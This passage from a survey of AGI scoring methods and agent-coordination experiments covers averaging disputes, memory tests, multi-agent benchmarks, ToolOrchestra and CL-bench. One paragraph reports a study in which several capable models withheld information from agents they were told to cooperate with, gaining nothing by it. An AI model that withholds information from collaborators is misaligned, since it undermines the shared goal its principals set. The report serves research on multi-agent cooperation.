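Newer models have superseded both GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), so these totals don't reflect the best current systems. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with most of the gain in reasoning, mathematics, hearing, vision and writing, and none in storing new memories.

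Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. Its tests include recalling a story or a short sequence after a delay, and carrying out a learned procedure when someone gives its name. Another test is whether a system keeps applying rules, preferences and corrections in the right setting without a reminder. An assistant that still applied the finance director's corrections a month later would pass that test.

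Retrieval is separate from storage and covers how fluently and accurately a system uses what it already knows. GPT-5 got 4 points for retrieval, all for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts. In on-the-spot reasoning, it got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, but zero for adaptation, which requires working out an unstated rule from feedback on its answers. Adaptation is close to seeing what a task requires without being told, so GPT-5 scored zero in two areas that matter for contextual understanding.

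Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge limits to their framework. It is a collection of tasks that people can assess by hand, with no automatic benchmark. It leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and it does not directly predict which jobs AI could automate. A system could score 100 with no information about a firm's accounts, although it would be able to learn about them.

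The tests measure each ability separately, which makes weaknesses easier to find. But a system made of specialists could raise its score by adding one for music or image recognition, so a high total would not show that its parts could work together on one job.

### The dispute over averaging

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average allows strength in one ability to make up for a complete lack of another. In people, learning depends on lasting memory and reasoning depends on working memory, so a severe weakness in one ability limits the rest. Fourati's alternative is the generalised mean. For n scores, s₁ to sₙ, it is:

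M_p = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, and as p falls toward minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

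Suppose a system scores 80% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth.

| Method | With the zero | With the zero raised to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 72% | 72% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 52% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 9% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 1% |

The ordinary average makes this system look almost three-quarters of the way to AGI, although it may be unable to remember anything. The geometric mean has the opposite problem, because a single zero makes the whole score zero, whatever else the system can do. Researchers can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small minimum value, or floor, but the score then depends heavily on the floor they choose. With a floor of 1% the geometric mean is 80^0.9, or about 52%, and with a floor of 0.0001% it is about 21%. Nobody can measure an ability finely enough to say which floor is right. Fourati uses 10⁻⁶, which equals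 0.0001% if read as a fraction of a perfect score.

Fourati's preferred measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 27% and 58% on the ordinary average in the same paper (the published total for GPT-5 is one point lower). Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability are different quantities and there is no reason to expect them to match.

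The stricter means also depend on how finely researchers divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% on reasoning as a whole, but Fourati calculates that the geometric mean of its scores on the five parts of reasoning is about 5%, because it scored zero on adaptation. A longer list of abilities gives a system more chances to score zero, so two researchers could get very different results from the same evidence.

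The dispute over which mean to use matters only for systems that fall short of AGI, because a system with full marks in every ability scores 100% under any of them. The objection to the ordinary average is sound. A score of 57% does not mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, and the last few points may be the hardest. But no value of p fixes this, because how much a missing ability matters depends on the job. The full profile of scores is more useful than any total, and Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence.

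### Missing memory and outside help

Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities directly, in part because a system might use "compensatory strategies" to get through broader tasks. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that this already happens with memory. A long context window can hold a user's earlier preferences, so the model seems to remember them until the window is cleared. Retrieval software searches a store of documents and puts the results into the window, so a good score may reflect the quality of the store. Both methods can hide that the model has learned nothing lasting.

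Reynolds accepts that notebooks and calculators make people more capable, but distinguishes help that extends an ability from help that replaces a missing one. To tell them apart, evaluators would test a system with all its support, then with weakened support (for example, 30% of the entries in its document store missing or corrupted), then with almost none. In Reynolds's invented example, one system's score falls from 80% to 70% to 65%, so it has some ability of its own. Another system's score falls from 80% to 45% to 20%, so most of its original score came from the support. Reynolds would base a system's score on its performance with weakened or minimal support.

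This conflicts with Burnell and colleagues' advice to judge the whole system, and the better choice depends on what the evaluation is for. A firm that wants next month's claims done correctly has little reason to care whether the policy is stored in the model's weights or in a file, but someone who wants to know whether the model can learn from experience has to take the file away. The masking argument is therefore a good objection to calling retrieval "memory" in a psychological sense, but a weaker one to composite systems, which are supposed to rely on their parts.

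External memory can still fail in ways that a short test would miss. A person or program has to decide what to record, and the software has to find the right note among thousands when nothing in the request points to it. A fair test of a composite system would leave the memory tools on, let notes accumulate for weeks, and then set a task that depends on an old note without mentioning it.

Reynolds also proposes a broader requirement, that abilities should persist and support one another. In people, for example, long-term knowledge can help to compensate when stress weakens working memory. This requirement comes from the philosophy of science, where a "homeostatic property cluster" is a set of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Reproduction and shared ancestry, for instance, keep together the properties that members of a species have in common.

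Reynolds would measure this with three indices. The profile index shows whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses after delays, reworded questions or the loss of tools. The learning index shows how much of its original score a system keeps when evaluators teach it new items and retest it after one day, three days and a week, in fresh sessions without tools. The error index shows whether mistakes decrease over repeated attempts with feedback. The combined score is the geometric mean of the three, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.55, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.67.

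A model with fixed weights would score close to zero on the learning index, no matter how well its harness kept notes. All three indices measure persistence more directly than mutual support. To test mutual support, researchers would have to weaken one ability and see whether others made up for it, and Reynolds leaves such experiments for later. The numbers in the proposal are illustrations and do not come from tests of real models.

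Reynolds also wants to replace the equal weights, partly because a system that stores nothing cannot build on experience. But the example weights lower storage from 10% to 7% of the total and raise GPT-5's published score from 57% to about 64%. This happens because the weights are based mainly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people. Healthy adults all have some long-term memory, so researchers can learn little from such data about a mind that has none.

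### The Kardashev-style scale

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) puts more emphasis on what a system can do with tools, over time and in a team. The name refers to Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use. The levels run from AAI-0 (fixed automation) through AAI-1 (agents built on language models), AAI-2 (systems that improve themselves) and AAI-3 ("baby AGI") to AAI-4 (full AGI). Chojecki scores ten qualities, including planning, memory, tool use and coordination, and a system must meet numerical thresholds to reach each level.

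To reach AAI-1, a system must use at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions change slightly. For higher levels, a score from 0 to 1 replaces the tool count. It combines the share of required tools the system uses, its success when their interfaces change, and the number of kinds of tool. The minimum score is 0.5 for AAI-2, 0.7 for AAI-3 and 0.8 for AAI-4.

The coordination score compares several agents with one agent on the same tasks, with the same tools and total budget. This is the fair baseline that Tomašev and colleagues' main sign of a patchwork AGI lacked. The basic calculation is:

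coordination benefit = (team's score − single agent's score) / (1 − single agent's score)

If one agent scores 0.6 and the team scores 0.8, the team has achieved half of the possible improvement, so the benefit is 0.5. Chojecki then reduces the benefit to penalise conflicts, loops and excessive communication. A 20% penalty would lower it to 0.4, which is enough to pass the gate for AAI-2 (0.2) but not the gates for AAI-3 (0.5) or AAI-4 (0.7).

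Under these gates, a single agent that scored 0.95 on everything else but gained nothing from working in a team would get zero for coordination, and so could not reach AAI-3. Its overall index would also be zero, because the index is a weighted geometric mean. Most scales allow a composite system to qualify, but this one oddly penalises a unified system that doesn't benefit from teamwork.

Another gate, for AAI-3, is more useful for judging joined tools. A system must find and install a new kind of tool by itself and do better on tasks that require it, and the improvement must disappear when evaluators disable the tool. This comes close to testing Drexler's claim that a collection of services could extend itself. AAI-3 also requires a system to keep project knowledge for at least 30 days, which covers part of contextual understanding.

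These gates have had very little testing. Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, which can show how the scoring works but not whether a coordination score of 0.5 marks a real difference in ability. The thresholds are default values that people in each field may tighten.

### How the scales compare

| Scale | Basis | Result | Contextual understanding | Could a composite qualify? |
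|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Percentile among skilled adults, and range of tasks | Levels 0 to 5 | Learning new skills, with no set test | Yes, if it can learn new skills |
| Degrees of generality | Range of task domains | G.0 to G.5 | Vague objectives, graded under goal complexity | Yes, the rating can include tools |
| Cognitive framework | Percentile among adults on ten faculties | Profile without a total | Covers learning, memory and social cognition, but many tests are missing | Yes, evaluators judge the whole system |
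| AGI Score | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | 0 to 100% | Tests memory storage and adaptation | Unclear, especially if its memory is external |
| Stability indices | Persistence of abilities | 0 to 1 | Tests lasting learning without tools | Only if it holds up with its support weakened or removed |
| Kardashev-style scale | Ten qualities of autonomous systems | AAI-0 to AAI-4 | Requires memory over 30 days or more at AAI-3 | Yes, and higher levels require a benefit from teamwork |

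None of the six scales fully tests whether a system recognises what a situation requires when nobody points it out. The AGI Score comes closest with its adaptation tasks, but these give the system feedback after each answer. An assistant that sends the manager's own claim to the manager may get no feedback until an auditor finds the mistake.

### What levels settle and what they leave open

Aguilera Briones examines how different definitions would judge one common claim, that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not apply to newer systems:

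- A definition based on task performance could accept the claim, provided that evaluators considered the chosen tasks broad enough.
- Levels of AGI placed the systems at Emerging, below Competent.
- The AGI Score rejected the claim, because the systems lacked some of the abilities of a well-educated adult, above all long-term memory storage.
- A definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills also rejected it. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which people find easy.
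- A definition based on economic work could not decide without evidence that AI was replacing workers across many occupations.

The same system may therefore pass if it has to beat a "well-educated adult" on many tasks, but it fails if it has to match that adult's whole range of abilities. More test results would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about which standard to use.

A good scale fixes the human standard and the range of abilities in advance, so nobody can pick favourable tasks after seeing the results. Levels of AGI also explains what part autonomy plays. The AGI Score is less clear, since its definition does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. This matters for contextual understanding because an assistant might correctly answer "Who should approve this claim?" but never raise the question without being asked.

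People still have to choose the scale and decide how much breadth is enough, who certifies the result, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones proposes recording these choices openly and rating each definition on five criteria, such as whether competent evaluators could agree on the outcome of its test. The proposal is untested. One person chose the definitions, devised the criteria and assigned the ratings, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent evaluators might reach different results.

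These choices can have commercial consequences, as they did in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. According to public reports, the terms in force from 2019 let OpenAI decide when it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and the remaining payments independent of technological milestones.

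## Controlled experiments on coordinating tools and agents

Drexler and Ngo disagreed in 2019 about whether coordinated services could keep up with a unified system, but neither had experiments to draw on. Researchers have since run several. In most, they give the same tasks to one agent and to a team, or to the same model under two arrangements, and compare success rates.

### One agent against four kinds of team

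Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest of these experiments, at Google and MIT. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*; the figures here are those of the preprint. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, all of which require an agent to act, look at the result and adjust. Each model worked in five arrangements:

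- **Single agent:** one model works through the task in one loop, with its whole history available.
- **Independent:** several agents attempt the task separately, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the task, sends the parts to other agents, and checks and combines what they return.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate their findings directly until they reach a consensus.
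- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send each other some messages.

One Anthropic model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. All five arrangements had the same tools, task instructions and total budget. Because teams split the budget, each member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

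The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
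| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Centralised teams raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent teams lowered it on crafting from 56.8% to 17.0%. On average, over all benchmarks and arrangements, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%. Small differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench mean little, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks and a typical result could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

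Records of individual runs suggest why the two extremes differ. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings. A single agent explored these one after another, and its searches were narrow and shallow. Crafting a diorite wall, by contrast, takes three steps: look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft. Centralised teams had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used up budget the team needed for reasoning.

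These results offer some support for both Drexler and Ngo. Financial analysis consists partly of loosely connected blocks of knowledge, as Drexler expected of much work, while the crafting tasks are like Ngo's example of writing an essay, where each step depends on everything before it. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and crafting 0.42 on the researchers' complexity scale from 0 to 1, so a score for overall difficulty would not have distinguished them.

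The budgets may not have been equal. The preprint reports an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every arrangement (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). But it also reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams, though the two had almost the same average success rate. That would mean the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the losses are stronger evidence against teams, and part of the gain in finance may have come from extra computation.

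### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that a team tends to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, because coordination always uses some of a team's resources and a capable agent leaves less room for improvement.

The threshold comes from an equation that the researchers fitted to all 260 results. Ignoring other terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. However, the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

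The rule also has exceptions. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams did worse on command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The rule did better within the two benchmarks that the researchers ran on only eight models, where it was right for 94% of the 16 model-benchmark pairs.

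Results from the same benchmark also resemble one another, so 260 results from six benchmarks contain less information than 260 independent ones. After adjusting for this, the researchers no longer found statistically significant evidence that adding agents helps less when a single agent already scores high. They still found that success is generally higher on tasks single agents do well. They treat this as confirmation of the threshold, but it would be true even if teams helped equally on every task. The 45% threshold is therefore best used as a rule of thumb.

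The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among results not used to fit it. An equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. Adding 16 more parameters, including all the measures of coordination, raises that by 0.013.

The equation is better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting a score. It picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of withheld configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for an equation based on the model's ability alone. But the withheld configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the equation did not predict success rates on it well. A firm whose work resembles one of the six could use the equation to choose a design, but it does not yet describe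 how agents combine in general.

If the threshold is roughly right, teams of agents will stop being worthwhile on more and more tasks as models improve and a single agent passes 45% on them, but will remain useful on harder tasks. That would fit the reading of "stepping stone" in which composite systems come first and a unified system later replaces them, although the replacement would happen task by task.

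### How errors spread in a team

In the preprint, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. The researchers estimated these figures from the text of each run, based on how much extra work arose when coordination went wrong, with the single agent set at 1. The number of failed tasks rose far less, with a team's failure rate only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The amplification figure also had no significant effect of its own on success in the fitted equation.

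Still, the ranking makes sense. Nothing in an independent team compares the agents' answers, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the result. An orchestrator can catch the mistake, as the checks did in the calculation of how errors compound over 20 steps.

The breakdown by type of error is more informative about contextual understanding. One type was context omission, where an agent fails to use established information that it needs for the next step. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams, 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised teams. Centralised teams, which have an orchestrator, therefore lost track of context less often than single agents, which had the whole history. This counts against the worry that handovers mainly lose information, at least for short tasks. Coordination also caused failures, such as agents misreading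 a message or disagreeing about who should do what. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for communication.

### Copies in different roles

Nearly all the teams consisted of copies of one model with different instructions, which is the superficial specialisation that Genewein and colleagues described. They had no separately trained experts in accounting or law. The experiment therefore tests whether dividing work among copies helps, not whether a team of real specialists would do better.

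The researchers tested 13 mixed teams of stronger and weaker models on the web-browsing benchmark. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their strongest member. Centralised teams from all three companies did better with strong models as the workers than as the orchestrator. This is a little surprising given Ngo's argument that the overseer needs broad understanding, but the result comes from one benchmark, and even the weaker orchestrators were general language models.

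Smaller studies also find that putting models together can make them perform worse. Stanford HAI (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, reported that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test in which eight models had instructions to maximise a group's revenue and could help one another without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to separate a lack of skill from a lack of cooperation, and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

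Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that failed because they lacked skill, and small incentives to share information helped those that withheld it. Some of the losses in team experiments may therefore come from how current models behave toward one another. Better training could reduce these losses, but a task whose steps all depend on each other would still be hard to divide.

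### ToolOrchestra

If prompting a model to act as orchestrator works unevenly, an alternative is to train one for the job. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, to coordinate three kinds of tool. It could use basic tools, including web search and a program for running code, specialised models for programming and mathematics, and general models, including GPT-5, which was much stronger than the orchestrator.

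The orchestrator works in the usual agent loop of reasoning, tool calls and results, for up to 50 turns. Some of its tools are themselves models, and another language model wrote the descriptions of these tools based on how those models performed on ten sample tasks.

Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process makes the better-scoring ones more likely. An attempt that fails to solve the task scores zero. One that succeeds receives

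R = M · P

where M is a list of measurements of the attempt and P is a list of the user's preferences. The measurements are whether the attempt was correct, how cheap and how fast it was, and how often it used each tool. The method rescales each of them from 0 to 1 among the attempts at the same task. The preferences, also between 0 and 1, state how much the user cares about each item. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products gives the score.

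Suppose a user gives a weight of 1 to correctness, 0.5 to low cost, 0.5 to using a private document search, and 0 to everything else. A correct attempt that was the cheapest in its group and used the private search most would score 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. A correct attempt that was the most expensive and never used the private search would score 1, and a wrong attempt would score 0 however cheap it was. Training compares each score with the group's average, so it would reinforce the first attempt and discourage the third. Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices between training tasks so that the orchestrator could not learn to rely on the same tools every time.

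They tested the result on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields.

| System | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | Basic tools | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | Basic tools and other models | 30.6% |
| Trained orchestrator | Basic tools and other models | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | None | 23.4% |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1% |
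| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2% |
| Trained orchestrator | Basic tools and a new set of models without GPT-5 | 22.0% |

The trained orchestrator beat GPT-5 with basic tools by two points. It also cost less, averaging 9.2 US cents per question across this exam and a second benchmark of factual questions, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5. These results are from 2025, and GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model, so they don't show whether such an orchestrator would beat the best single model today.

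GPT-5 was one of the orchestrator's own tools. The untrained model gained about 26 points when it could call stronger models, and training added 6.5 more. With a different set of tools that lacked GPT-5, the trained orchestrator's score fell to 22.0%, slightly below GPT-5's score without tools. The new set still included strong general models such as Claude Opus 4.1, and it differed from the old one in other ways, so the missing GPT-5 may not explain the whole drop. The experiment shows that a small model can learn when a large one is worth paying for, but not that narrow specialists can replace a generalist.

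Skill at choosing tools seems to be partly separate from general ability. GPT-5 did worse with the full set of tools than with the basic ones because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. The small orchestrator made more balanced choices, and with the unfamiliar set of models it still scored higher than GPT-5 (16.4%) or Claude Opus 4.1 (17.8%) in the same role. This is good evidence for Drexler's view that coordination can itself be a bounded service, as long as some of the services it coordinates are general.

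The orchestrator's advantage was less certain on a test of tool use in customer service and similar settings, where it scored 80.2% and GPT-5 scored 77.7%. OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on that test, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce that score.

### Planning everything first or deciding step by step

A single model can coordinate tools without a team. It can write out a complete workflow in advance, which ordinary software then runs, or it can choose each tool call after seeing the previous result. *AGENTORCH* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) compared these two methods. Its benchmark consists of 650 business procedures from Workato, an automation software company that employs several of the researchers. The procedures use simulated versions of services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. Each procedure has several variants with different inputs or errors, 3,220 in all.

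In the first condition, the model receives a description of the procedure and of 64 tools, and writes one workflow without seeing the data it will run on. The workflow may contain branches, loops and instructions for handling errors, but nobody can change it once it starts, and it has to work for every variant. In the second condition, the model sees the input, makes one tool call, reads the result and decides what to do next. Both conditions use the same model and the same tools.

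The main score is the average of two parts. The first measures whether the system used the prescribed tools in the right order with the right inputs, and the second measures whether it made the required changes and no others. Across 31 models, this score averaged 13.8% for whole plans and 46.4% for step-by-step work, and every model scored higher step by step.

Much of this gap comes from runs that produced no scorable output, rather than from adapting to intermediate results. On average, this happened in 70.7% of the whole-plan runs and 0.5% of the step-by-step runs, and these runs counted as zero. Dividing the whole-plan average of 13.8% by the 29.3% of runs that did produce something gives about 47%, almost the same as the step-by-step average. That figure overstates how good the plans were, because the easier procedures and stronger models probably account for more of the usable ones.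 But it shows that the weaker models' main difficulty was writing a valid workflow at all.

Several follow-up tests support this. Most of the invalid workflows that models later repaired had the right general form but gave a tool the wrong kind of input or referred incorrectly to an earlier result. Scores rose by an average of 10 points when six models built the workflow piece by piece, with a program checking each piece but not running anything. Running the workflow and letting the model revise it raised scores by 6.2 points for eight models. In the three models examined more closely, 93% of that gain came from making invalid workflows valid. Showing a model the actual input before it wrote the plan made almost no difference on average.

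The strongest models are more useful for studying adaptation, because most of their plans run. The table adds a stricter measure, the share of runs in which both the changes made and the final output were correct.

| Model | Main score, whole plan | Main score, step by step | Correct result, whole plan | Correct result, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | 50.8% | 4.3% | 30.1% |
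| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 50.1% | 10.3% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 59.9% | 68.4% | 32.3% | 55.3% |

Liu and colleagues stress that the gap between step-by-step and whole-plan results on the main score has shrunk by about 79%, from 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 for Claude Opus 5. On the stricter measure, however, it has hardly changed, from 25.7 to 23.0 points. Only 6.2% of Claude Opus 5's whole-plan runs produced nothing to score. Even if all of those had been correct, its whole-plan result on the stricter measure would still have been almost 17 points below its step-by-step result.

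That remainder is the better evidence that seeing what happens along the way matters. It still doesn't isolate that effect, because working step by step also means making one small decision at a time, and Liu and colleagues say that their comparison cannot separate the two. The average gap on the main score was only modestly larger in variants where the researchers deliberately made a tool fail (36.5 points) than in the others (32.2 points), though the two groups contained different procedures.

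A written workflow can also respond to intermediate results that its author foresaw, for example by sending any claim above a certain sum to a second approver. The experiment hardly tests unforeseen cases, because each task came with a prescribed procedure and following it raised the score.

The results qualify the calculation of how errors compound. Whole plans became less accurate as procedures grew longer, from 18.8% for one or two tool calls to 8.3% for six or more. Step-by-step accuracy stayed between 45% and 47%, though it should have fallen too if errors had simply multiplied. The main score gives partial credit, and these procedures are short, so it would be rash to expect the same over a hundred steps. In the three models the researchers highlight for this comparison, step-by-step work also needed 23 times as many model calls on average and 3.6 times as much generated text.

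### How many agents?

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of their teams, up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. The researchers' fitted curve implies that doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns, so under a fixed budget, each agent has little left for reasoning as the team grows.

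In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software engineering, in which he argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. The agents took fixed roles, such as product manager, architect and engineer, and built web applications including a shop and a library system. The number of tokens per agent fell until the team reached about eight agents, then rose.

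Wu and colleagues call this the optimal team size, but tokens per agent is a poor guide to how many agents a developer should use. The total number of tokens kept rising as the team grew, so eight agents cost more than four. The extra cost might be worth it if the larger team built better applications, but this part of the study did not measure quality at each size.

The second part did measure quality. Wu and colleagues designed a team in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator, and compared it with two existing systems on five applications. The team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, another team of agents with assigned roles, but used four times as many tokens. It scored 85.7% against 82.0% for Claude Code, the single-agent baseline, with similar token use, but took about a third longer.

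A lead of under four points on five applications is weak evidence, especially as the team's results varied widely. It completed 78% of the equipment-borrowing application in one comparison and 100% in the other, although the two comparisons used different numbers of model calls. The larger difference between the two teams suggests that how a team is organised can matter more than whether a team is used.

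### Breadth and lasting improvement

All of these benchmarks use tasks that were chosen in advance and supplied with suitable tools. The strongest claim for joined tools is that they can also handle tasks nobody prepared for. ToolOrchestra came closest to testing this by swapping in unfamiliar models, but it replaced one mathematics model with another and kept the same kinds of question. A real test would use tasks that fall in the gaps between Drexler's tiles and count how often the system finds or builds what it lacks.

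Average success rates also don't show whether a team of agents can solve problems that no member could solve alone, which matters for the patchwork AGI hypothesis. A team that raises success in financial analysis from 35% to 63% may only be solving more reliably what each member could already solve on some attempts. To find out, researchers would have to give the single agent many attempts at every task and see which ones it never solves.

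The experiments were further from measuring lasting growth in ability. AgentOrch resets its simulated services after every run, and ToolOrchestra's orchestrator stops learning when training ends. The revised workflows in AgentOrch came closest to lasting improvement. Models that were given a workflow's runs on two variants of a procedure revised the workflow, raising its score by an average of 6.1 points on other variants. The firm could keep the better version, but each revision helped with only one procedure, mostly by correcting the workflow's format.

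Testing Drexler's claim that a collection of services could extend itself would require a much longer experiment. Researchers would have to run a composite system for months on unfamiliar work, let it make and keep new tools, and compare it with a single general model that had the same starting tools and budget. They could then remove the new tools, as Chojecki proposes, to measure how much of any improvement depended on them.

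## Tests of whether systems understand new context

Each of the three abilities that make up contextual understanding now has at least one serious test. CL-bench tests learning from supplied material, Continual Learning Bench tests keeping what one has learned, and ARC-AGI-3 tests working out what an unfamiliar situation requires. CL-bench and Continual Learning Bench come from different groups, despite their similar names. The experiments on tools and teams were not designed to measure contextual understanding.

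### Learning from supplied material

Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University published CL-bench in February 2026. Its 1,899 tasks depend on 500 contexts, each a body of material that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. Experts invented some of the material, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country. They also altered real documents and collected obscure or very recent ones. Some contexts contain only data, such as measurements of electrons moving through a magnetic field, and the model has to find the law behind them. The context window contains everything the model needs, so it doesn't have to search for information. When the researchers removed the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

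OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the most of the ten models tested, and the average was 17.2%. Models did relatively well when the material stated explicit rules. For example, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts. They did worst when they had to find patterns in data or reason inside a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of those tasks on average. More reasoning helped GPT-5.1 only slightly, raising its score from 21.2% to 23.7%.

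In one task, the context is the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones, with functions for navigation, cargo and safety. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 by drone D-998 in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks with force_launch_override, a function that does not exist. The model's instructions are to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only documented functions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the invented function, but its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, and it never entered the drone's number or the destination. It failed because it met only two of the task's four requirements.

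Such failures were typical. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% misapplied it and 35.3% broke a formatting instruction. Many answers did more than one of these. Higher-scoring models tended to ignore the context less often but misapplied it about as often as the others.

These results predate the current frontier models. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* reports that four of those models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, scored between 90.6% and 99.7% on GraphWalks, a test of handling long inputs. We can't infer from these scores how the models would do on CL-bench, because Dou and colleagues regard handling long inputs as necessary but not sufficient for context learning. Nor can we assume that newer models would do better, since GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below the older GPT-5.1 on that benchmark.

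### What a score of 23.7% means

CL-bench counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every one of its rubrics, which are yes-or-no requirements that experts wrote for that task. Tasks have 16.6 rubrics on average. Suppose every task had 17, and a model had a 92% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would solve 0.92¹⁷, or about 24%, of the tasks, which is almost exactly GPT-5.1's score. A model could therefore meet 92% of the requirements and still fail about three tasks out of four. Small improvements in meeting the rubrics would also raise the score sharply, to 60% if the model met 97% of them and 84% if it met 99%.

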